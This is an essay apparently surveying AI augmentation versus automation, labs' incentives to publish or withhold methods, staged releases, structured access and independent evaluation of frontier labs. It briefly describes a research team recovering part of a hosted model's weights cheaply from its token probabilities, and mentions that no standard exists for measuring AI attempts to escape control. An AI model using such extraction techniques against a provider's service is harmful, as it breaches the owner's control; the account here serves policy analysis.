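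They favour openly published, reproducible research, with limits where misuse is a serious danger, and regret that industrial labs have become more secretive. Publishing a good AI research collaborator would help academic safety groups. It would also give every developer with enough chips the speed-up that Anthropic now has.

### Skills that an agent has less use for

*Differential development* means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Here, that means focusing on work that helps people the most relative to how much autonomy it adds to AI.

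*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether favouring tools over agents reduces the danger. Language models that can plan but don't act seem useful and mostly harmless, so one could promote them and restrict agents. But if people build agents anyway, those agents can immediately use all the planning ability developed by then. The post considers the opposite policy of speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, so that the first influential agents are still weak.

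The opposite policy is risky because it brings forward the danger it is meant to reduce and depends on people learning from the weak agents in time. The worry about accumulated ability is still reasonable. It applies to anything that makes a model a better planner, but much less to work that improves the person's side of the collaboration.

Interfaces are the best example of research that helps people without making AI more autonomous. A display that groups a thousand changed lines of code by purpose, and marks which ones the tests cover, helps a reviewer but is no use to an unattended agent. It also gives people less reason to remove the reviewer. In the earlier example, skipping a three-hour review gives a fourfold gain. If the review took half an hour, the gain would be only 1.5-fold.

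Explanations are useful only if they help people find mistakes. Gwern cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that an AI summarizing its own proposal may leave out an important drawback or present the proposal in the most attractive light. A persuasive explanation could make people check less. Developers should measure how many planted errors people catch with the explanation, and give less weight to how much people like it.

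Accurate confidence estimates help both people and autonomous agents. A model is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A person who has time to check only 20 of 100 answers can check the 20 least certain. An agent can use the same estimates to decide which answers to redo without human help.

An agent that stops to ask before an irreversible step is safer than one that guesses, because a person makes the decision. But people will also leave such an agent alone for longer.

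*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains models to ask. Ordinary training from human feedback scores one reply at a time, which favours a complete-looking answer to a vague request. Wu and colleagues instead had another model play the user and continue the conversation in several ways after each possible reply. The reply's reward was

R = average over the simulated conversations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity),

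where a language model judged the interactivity. A short question could now earn more than a long answer if it led to a better document in the end. In tests with simulated users, task performance was 18.5% higher on average than with the comparison methods. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%.

The simulated user knew the goal and revealed it only when the model asked. An agent working alone with complete instructions doesn't need to ask, so skill at asking should be of little use to it. Judging a step by its effect on the final result is a more general skill, and agents need it for long tasks. Wu and colleagues tested the model in conversations, which leaves open whether it also got better at working alone.

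### How to tell whether the skills transfer

Most benchmarks don't measure how well AI helps people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI solve a task together and receive one score. These tests are slower and more expensive than automatic ones because they need many people with similar skills, but they would give labs a target other than how well AI performs alone.

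Evaluators who measure only the joint score of a person and an AI system could still reward systems that replace people. Suppose a person working alone scores 50. With system A, which scores 40 on its own, the person scores 70. With system B, which scores 75 on its own, the person scores 76. System B has the higher joint score, although the person adds almost nothing. Evaluators could also report how far the team beats the better of its two members, which is 20 points for A and one point for B.

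Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A centaur evaluation might therefore need regular updates as models improve, or the best strategy for its tasks will be to let the AI work without a person.

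Researchers could test whether training for collaboration also increases autonomy by starting with two copies of the same model. They would train one to ask questions, explain its work and hand decisions back, and give the other an equal amount of ordinary training. They would then measure what real people achieve with each copy and how many long tasks each copy completes alone. If people did clearly better with the collaborative copy but both copies performed equally well alone, the collaborative skills would not have transferred to autonomous work.

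The comparison has to be precise enough to rule out a small gain in autonomy. The confidence intervals on METR's time horizon are too wide for this, so success rates would work better. If both copies complete about half of the tasks, around 4,800 independent attempts by each would measure the difference to within two percentage points.

Researchers should also give both copies the same brief reinforcement learning training on agent tasks. If the collaborative copy improved faster, its earlier training would have made autonomy easier to add, and anyone could add it once the weights were public. No published study appears to include this comparison.

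A model that augments people could still speed up the development of autonomous systems, because AI researchers might use it to build them. An assistant with expert knowledge of hospital wards would help them less with this than one with expert knowledge of training AI models.

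## How does the profit in replacing labour affect what labs publish and how it is used?

A general model can help people do a job or do the job without them, and whoever uses the model mostly decides which. That decision depends largely on money, as does a lab's decision about what to publish. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that researchers, companies and governments have too much incentive to replace workers and too little to make them more capable. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which is whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The trap is an economy where machines imitate people so well that most workers lose their bargaining power, and with it any means of improving their position.

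### Why imitating workers is attractive

Researchers who try to copy a human skill already know that the task is possible and useful, because people do it. A professor can easily give such a project to a student. It is harder to think of a worthwhile task that neither people nor machines have ever done.

The simplest way for a company to use a new machine is to swap it in for a person on one task and compare the results, because the rest of the business can stay as it is. Wages are often a company's largest cost, and many investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

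Taxes also encourage companies to replace workers. Brynjolfsson compares two American companies that each make $1 billion in profit using AI, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first pays payroll tax, and its employees pay income tax. Suppose an AI system that costs $62,000 a year could do the job of someone who earns $60,000. The employer also pays 7.65% payroll tax on the wage, so the employee costs $64,590. Switching to the AI would save the company $2,590, even though the AI costs more before tax. But if the AI cost only $5,000, the company would switch whatever the tax rules were. Tax reform therefore affects fewer decisions as AI gets cheaper.

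Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation creates far more value than automation in the long run. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. Most of the gains since then came from new products, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But a company that invents new kinds of work has to train people, whom competitors can then hire. If it cuts its wage bill instead, it keeps the savings, while the workers' families and towns bear much of the cost.

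The argument about bargaining power comes from the economics of contracts. Someone who controls something a business needs can demand a share of the profit. An employer can't own the knowledge in an employee's head, but it can own and copy software that contains the same knowledge.

Suppose an experienced insurance claims handler does work worth $150,000 a year, and a newcomer would do work worth $90,000. The insurer would lose $60,000 a year if it replaced the handler with a newcomer, so the handler can bargain for up to that much extra pay. The insurer then trains a model on the handler's past decisions, and a newcomer using it does work worth $140,000. If the model doesn't help the experienced handler, the handler can bargain for only up to $10,000 extra, even though a human still does the job. If the model also raised the value of the experienced handler's work to $200,000, the handler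 could again bargain for up to $60,000 extra.

A government could tax the owners of the machines and share the money. Brynjolfsson worries that people whose work nobody needs would have little power to stop a later government from ending the payments. Thinking Machines Lab shares this concern and argues that institutions that need nothing from people lose their reason to care about them.

### Proposals for pro-worker AI

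Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) agree in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* that the market is likely to underinvest in AI that helps workers. They blame the incentives of companies and developers, a widespread belief in automation, and path dependence, where past investment in one kind of technology makes more of it likely. A shorter version, *Building pro-worker AI*, defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". By that definition, the insurer's model is pro-worker for the newcomer in both cases, but for the experienced handler only in the second.

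They consider nine kinds of policy, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement, targeted investment in health care and education, and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. That protection could give the claims handler some say, or some payment, when an employer trains a model on their decisions. It might also make developers more cautious about training on the records of people working with AI.

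AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), which draws on a critique by the economist Joshua Gans, objects that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no government can plan. The insurer's model partly supports this objection, because an official examining only the model could not tell whom it would help. Brynjolfsson also noted that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice, and preferred broad tax and training incentives to rules about particular technologies. Such incentives don't require an official to classify each model.

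### Will full automation come anyway?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that trying to choose augmentation is futile. They run Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work tasks for training AI agents. They expect AI to help workers only until it can do the whole job. They point out that someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. In their view, companies and countries that refused such machines would fall behind.

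Barnett and colleagues also argue that nobody has much control over which technologies appear. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Ten years later, two inventors on different continents independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. The United States nearly ended its nuclear power programme, which might seem a counterexample, but they reply that coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

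If most inventions arrive this way, publishing a method makes it arrive only slightly sooner. This explanation fits DeepSeek's R1 paper, since several groups already had the idea, but it fits the transformer less well, because many experts didn't see its value even after reading about it. Barnett and colleagues also accept that restrictions can delay a technology, and a delay helps anyone who wants more time for safety research. Timing matters to their own company, Mechanize, too. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize predicts that a shortage of realistic training tasks will soon hold back reinforcement learning, and says it wants to remove that obstacle to speed up automation.

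The disagreement with Brynjolfsson is about who will do the new jobs that technology creates. In the past, people did them because machines couldn't. If AI can learn each new job as soon as it appears, two centuries of rising wages are a poor guide to future wages, and Brynjolfsson accepts that the past may not repeat itself. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found no occupation among the 950 they examined in which machine learning could do every task, but their study predates modern language models, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

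### Are people using AI to augment or to automate?

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and adds little else. In a *feedback loop*, the user sends back errors or brief corrections. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts *task iteration*, *validation* (having Claude check the user's work) and *learning* as augmentation.

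In a November 2025 sample, 52% of Claude conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software automate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half of use on its website.

In data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found slightly more augmentation on its website and a sharp fall in automation among customers who connect their own software. The fall may partly reflect how Anthropic counts, because Claude Code made up a growing share of these customers' use and splits a coding job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels separately. Anthropic also found that coding was still moving from the website to more automated uses.

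In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than those in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Part of the gap remained when both ran on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's classes of model, so the product itself seems to affect how much people delegate.

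Anthropic classifies conversations, not jobs, as automation or augmentation. A shopkeeper who has Claude translate a letter may never have employed a translator, in which case the automation replaces nobody. A lawyer who works closely with Claude on every document may stop needing an assistant, even though Anthropic would record those conversations as augmentation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

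Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and found no widespread job losses between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers show no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

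Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's categories to compare exposure to automation with exposure to augmentation. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of automation. Employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2.4 points more for each additional standard deviation of augmentation. AI may be better at replacing what people learn from textbooks than what they learn on the job, which would explain why young workers are more affected.

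Young workers' employment grew about 18 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but education could account for much of this gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts it to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 points less growth to 3 points more. Graduates may have had trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may hurt them most because it is good at what universities teach. Employment trends in the two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their findings as early signs and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

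Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. These companies use AI more than most, so they may be early examples of a wider change, or they may be unusual.

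Augmentation is hard to separate from substitution when companies hire fewer people. If a senior programmer uses AI to do work that a junior colleague would once have done, the AI augments the senior programmer and also replaces a junior one whom the company would otherwise have hired.

### Why some labs hide their methods and others give them away

The value of replacing labour gives labs a reason to keep methods secret. Suppose an employee costs $80,000 a year. An agent that does the whole job is worth up to $80,000 a year to the employer, while an assistant that makes the employee 20% more productive is worth about $16,000. Across 100,000 such jobs, that is up to $8 billion a year for the agent and about $1.6 billion for the assistant. If secrecy keeps rivals from copying the method for six months, the agent is worth up to $4 billion in that time and the assistant about $0.8 billion.

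A lab would earn much less than this after paying for computation and persuading employers to switch, but it would still have more reason to hide a method for training reliable agents than one for building slightly better assistants. This incentive comes from the profit rather than from replacing workers. If an assistant doubled each employee's output and the employer could sell the extra work, it would be worth as much as the agent, and a lab would have just as much reason to hide how it was built.

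Companies that make their money from something other than selling access to models may gain by giving models away. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, along with much of the training data, and anyone who runs them needs chips like the ones it sells. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model, and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Thinking Machines Lab makes money from fine-tuning, so a good open model can bring it customers.

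Giving a model away also costs less when it is behind the frontier, because customers who can buy a better model won't pay much for it. Suppose a company makes $5 billion a year in profit hosting other people's software, and could make another $100 million by selling access to its second-rate model. Giving the model away pays off if it raises the hosting profit by more than 2%. If the company later builds the best model available and could make $3 billion a year from it, giving that model away would have to raise the hosting profit by more than 60%. A company may therefore stop releasing its models once selling them would be profitable enough, even if its beliefs about safety and scientific freedom haven't changed. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, though he gave safety as the reason.

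Sellers of chips and hosting make money whether customers augment workers or replace them, but they may earn more from delegated work, so even a very open company can have a financial interest in autonomy. Running an agent all night takes more computation than answering a person's few questions a day. Anthropic found that the kinds of output people delegate most also tend to use the most tokens.

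### Publishing to attract researchers

Openness also helps labs recruit, because many researchers want other scientists to see their work. In January 2016, Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* prompted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to email Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sutskever accepted that if AI could suddenly improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

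The right to publish therefore served partly as compensation for researchers. A lab with a profitable product can offer them money and shares instead, so it has less need to let them publish.

Google DeepMind's growing secrecy may have made it harder to hire and keep research and engineering staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis of research and advanced engineering staff by the data company Zeki. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these staff for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules, which included the six-month embargo.

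The timing does not show that the rules caused the decline. Current and former employees also mentioned large cash offers from rivals, falling morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. DeepMind had also moved from open-ended research towards improving its Gemini models, which would have bothered some of the people who wanted to publish. Other labs' figures suggest that secrecy alone doesn't drive researchers away. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left and OpenAI hired 5.7, although both keep many of their methods secret. Meta, which had released many more model weights, hired three for each one who left.

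Departures can also undermine secrecy. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, a quarter went to Anthropic and 14% went to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had been helping lead Gemini, joined OpenAI in June 2026. If stricter publication rules encourage such moves, some of what a lab withholds from its papers will reach competitors anyway.

### Four combinations

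Openness and augmentation are separate choices, and real projects combine them in every way.

| | Augmenting people | Substituting for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | CollabLLM, a published method for training models to ask users what they want | OpenHands, open-source software that runs a model as a programmer |
| **Closed** | GitHub Copilot's original code suggestions | Customer service systems that handle billing problems through Claude |

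Any company can use CollabLLM's method without paying the researchers or sharing their aim, whereas programmers could not download the model behind Copilot. GitHub began charging individuals $10 a month for Copilot in 2022. A seller that charges per user loses revenue when a customer employs fewer programmers, so it has some reason to want customers to keep them. If it charges for computation instead, it can earn more as agents replace programmers.

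Anthropic reports that businesses that connect Claude to their own software commonly use it to automate support for payment and billing problems. It charges these businesses by the token, so its income depends on how much work Claude does, regardless of how many support staff they employ. Anthropic could still change its prices or ban a use it disliked, since the model runs through its service.

OpenHands began in March 2024 under the name OpenDevin, soon after the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a closed product that it called an AI software engineer. Volunteers set out to build an open version. Cognition kept its methods secret, but its announcement had shown them what to attempt. Anyone can now give OpenHands a programming task and leave it to work, and nobody can withdraw the copies people already have.

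### Publishing for one use and getting another

The developer chooses whether to publish, but the people who use the work largely decide whether it augments or replaces workers. A programmer can run OpenHands and carefully check every change it makes. A company can use CollabLLM to train a customer service chatbot that asks better questions and so solves more problems without passing them to an employee. The chatbot would help customers but replace the employees who used to answer them, even if the researchers had designed and tested the method entirely for collaboration.

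Keeping people involved in every task does not guarantee their jobs either. Suppose a published tool makes each worker k times as productive, wages stay the same, and competition passes the savings on to customers. If the elasticity of demand is ε, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about ε%, the number of workers changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1).

If the tool doubles productivity and ε is 1.5, employment rises by 41%. If ε is 0.5, it falls by 29%. Brynjolfsson's example of the first case is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry many more passengers but increased demand for flights so much that airlines needed more pilots. A company that prepares tax returns may be closer to the second case, because people don't file more returns when the price falls. The same tool, used just as collaboratively, could therefore create jobs in one industry and eliminate them in another.

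Publishing a method probably makes it harder for a lab to control how it is used. When several companies can offer the same method, competition pushes its price towards the cost of computation, which makes it cheaper both to assist workers and to replace them. A small clinic might be able to afford an AI assistant when it couldn't before, and an employer for whom an agent was slightly too expensive might now replace someone. Which effect is larger depends on wages, demand and how reliable the agent is, none of which the lab controls.

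### Does selling customisation protect the people who work?

Thinking Machines Lab says its business gives it better incentives than most labs have. It argues that a lab selling everyone the same model gains by absorbing each customer's distinctive knowledge, because that knowledge improves a product the customer's competitors can also buy. Thinking Machines sells ways to customise a model, so it gains when customers have special knowledge worth building in. It expects customers to benefit most when they own their AI and adapt it to their own goals.

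An insurer that fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep its claims records away from a general model that its rivals also use, and can take its model elsewhere if the price rises. The lab earns more from customers who return to retrain their models, which favours workplaces where people keep learning new things.

The argument is much weaker for employees. The customer is usually the employer, and customisation can move an employee's knowledge into weights that the employer owns. In the insurer's case, that reduced the experienced handler's bargaining power from $60,000 to $10,000. The insurer had a distinctive model and the lab had a paying customer, so both could be satisfied even though the handler was worse off. Brynjolfsson warned about knowledge moving from people to software that someone else owns. Thinking Machines warns about AI labs absorbing their customers' knowledge, but an employer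 can absorb its employees' knowledge in much the same way.

A lab's interests are closer to a worker's when the worker is its customer. A self-employed translator who fine-tunes a model on past translations owns the result and can use it to take on more work, and no employer can keep the model and dismiss the translator. The translator still has to compete with agencies that may use similar models without a translator.

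Thinking Machines charges for its fine-tuning service, Tinker, by the token. Training an agent by reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, so the company may earn more from a customer who wants to automate a job than from one who wants a better writing assistant. It says it does not oppose automation for its own sake and that machines should do what they can do reliably alone, so serving that customer wouldn't necessarily conflict with its principles.

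Thinking Machines' essay gives no figures on how customers use their models. A fair test would follow organisations for a few years after they fine-tune a model and record whether they retrain it as their staff learn new things, how many people they hire for the same work, and what those people earn. If customers mostly train a model once and then hire fewer people, Thinking Machines' incentives would align with the interests of the organisations that pay it, but not with those of the people whose knowledge it wants to preserve.

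## Which limits on publication have been tried or proposed, and what do they cost?

Labs have tried several arrangements between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Withholding a method slows a lab's rivals only until they find it themselves, but outside researchers who could never have found it must wait until the lab releases it. For example, if rivals would find the method in six months and the lab withholds it for two years, outside researchers wait four times as long as rivals.

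A limit is also less likely to work if any one lab can publish on its own. If five labs know a method and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8⁵). Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the *unilateralist's curse*, because whoever is most willing to act decides for everyone. Finally, a limit does more harm if it stops outsiders from checking what a lab claims about its systems.

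### Review before publication

Under the mildest limit, researchers consider possible harms before they publish, and usually publish anyway. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, made six recommendations of this kind in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It wanted researchers to report more about their work and discuss its consequences openly. It also wanted research managers to review projects earlier and praise staff who spot a danger, and conferences to consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

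In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of broader impact. A year later it moved the question of impact into a checklist. Neither version applied to work released only as a blog post or code. Partnership on AI found that some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their concern, while others cared but did not know how to predict them.

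A review delays other developers by a few weeks at most, unless it leads a lab to withhold something. But any lab can do one alone, and it can make outside scrutiny easier. For instance, Partnership on AI asked authors to state how much computation they had used. Five years later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited information about compute as an example of what the company could not share publicly.

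Reviews take researchers' time, and Partnership on AI listed a false sense of security among the risks of its own proposals. Researchers who have written a paragraph about misuse may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November.

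OpenAI and several universities used the nine months to study the risks. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's news stories a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave stories from the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

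The harm OpenAI had worried about most did not visibly follow the release, but that does not show the fear was groundless. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing.

The two Brown University students released their copy in August, six months after the announcement. They worked from OpenAI's paper and used about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing. OpenAI therefore delayed a capable outsider by only six months, although it withheld the full model for nine.

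Staged release still let outsiders check the model, because anyone could test the smaller versions and OpenAI gave some universities early access to the largest. Copying a frontier model now costs far more than $50,000, so a developer that staged its release today might gain more time than OpenAI did.

### Access without the weights

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an online service and did not release the model's weights. Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the framework for judging when publication helps attackers, later called this *structured access*. The developer can watch for misuse, block a customer and change the model for everyone at once. Any lab can do this alone and usually makes money from it. However, rivals can still distil the model by training their own on its outputs.

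When a developer controls access to a model, outsiders can test how it behaves, but they can't study its internal workings or count on it staying available. In March 2023, OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about 100 papers had used. Shutting it down would have made those experiments impossible to repeat. OpenAI kept the model available to researchers after they complained, but the decision was entirely its own.

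Giving researchers more detailed access can also reveal more of the model. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini at Google DeepMind used token probabilities from OpenAI's service to work out the last layer of two of its smaller models for less than $20. OpenAI then restricted the features that made this possible, although researchers also use token probabilities for harmless work.

Companies can refuse access too. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend the accounts of people who test their models for dangers in good faith. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The institute could presumably have bought ordinary access, but ordinary customers can't turn off the safeguards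 to find out what a model can do.

### Anthropic's policy on capability research

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also promised to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it.

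Anthropic's restraint about demonstrations kept a capable chatbot from the public for roughly half a year, until OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It now sells some of the most capable models in the world. If Cottier is right that news of GPT-3's abilities sped up other labs more than the details of its training did, Anthropic has given up the more important half of its policy.

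Anthropic has mostly kept to the other half, publishing a lot of safety and interpretability research and very little about how it trains its best models. Agent software is a partial exception. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting models to tools and data, which OpenAI adopted a few months later. The standard makes agents more useful, but other companies could have written something like it themselves.

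Nobody outside Anthropic can say how long its secrecy about training has delayed rivals, because that depends on which of its methods they have already found. OpenAI and DeepMind only postponed their papers on GPT-3 and Gopher, so others could eventually compare what those labs had known with what everyone else knew. If a lab never publishes, outsiders can't make that comparison.

### Announcing a result and withholding the method

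A lab can also announce a discovery while keeping the details secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

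They did publish what defenders most need to know, which is that the new post-quantum encryption standards do not share the weaknesses. A bank can switch to those standards without learning which of its current algorithms is flawed. Both companies moved their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Cryptography is an unusually good case for withholding a method, because the defence already exists and defenders can adopt it without knowing the details of the attack.

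The secret may not last until everyone has switched, though. Two labs found such weaknesses independently within months, and they warned that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Their announcement also told everyone else that there was something to find, and that it was not in the post-quantum standards. Suppose each other group with a good enough model would take 24 months on average to find the same weaknesses. The chance that k such groups all fail to do so in the seven months to the end of June 2027 is

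e^(−7k/24),

which is 75% for one group and 23% for five. The time between the two labs' discoveries would be useful evidence of the true rate, but that is among the things the companies withheld.

Neither company could have kept this secret alone. If OpenAI had published the details, Anthropic's silence would have protected nobody.

Outsiders also struggled to judge how serious the problem was. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" on December 2, but the same day it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin owners still don't know whether the discoveries affect the elliptic-curve mathematics that Bitcoin's signatures rely on. The Record reported that Britain's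 cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, did confirm that the discovery was valid.

A lab can sometimes prove that it has broken a code without revealing how, by decrypting a message that outsiders encrypted. But this would still show which algorithm is weak. In defence of their work, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. The public can rely on that process only if people eventually disclose the attempts that succeed.

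### Who checks the evidence that labs keep secret?

Independent evaluators can examine secret evidence on the public's behalf. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said some safety information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see it and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside a lab could take its secrets to a rival. Another person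 told Reuters that the information labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both labs wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it removed secret details but did not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

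The labs' worry is reasonable, since employees who change jobs already carry methods between companies. But one remedy under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, it would rule out some useful comparisons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, all in the same exercise. The report noted any redactions that were important to its conclusions, so protecting secrets need not ruin an assessment.

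METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic had been.

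In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version of the risk report would have had little basis for disagreeing with Anthropic about the threshold.

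An evaluator's word is a weaker substitute for publication when experts can't agree on what the evidence means. METR reported that much of what Anthropic redacted from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. More readers would have helped most with that material. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Auditors have no agreed standard for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and scientists would have to debate the evidence in public to develop one.

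### Safety reasons and business reasons

A detail that would help a rival train better models faster is a trade secret, and people who fear a race would also consider it dangerous to publish. A lab can therefore honestly cite safety as a reason for withholding it, even if it would have done so anyway to protect its profits. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for METR's unredacted report, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing information. White (2026) wrote that it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

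The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public but asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's request helps to distinguish concern about acceleration from the desire for commercial advantage. A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so giving it the report would not speed up AI development unless the report leaked. A company may reasonably judge that risk too high. But a lab worried only about acceleration should be willing to look for a secure way to show the evidence to the people who oversee it, such as letting them read it on the company's premises. If it refuses every such arrangement, commercial advantage becomes a more likely explanation. Reuters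 noted that AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations before possible share sales, so the commercial stakes are large.

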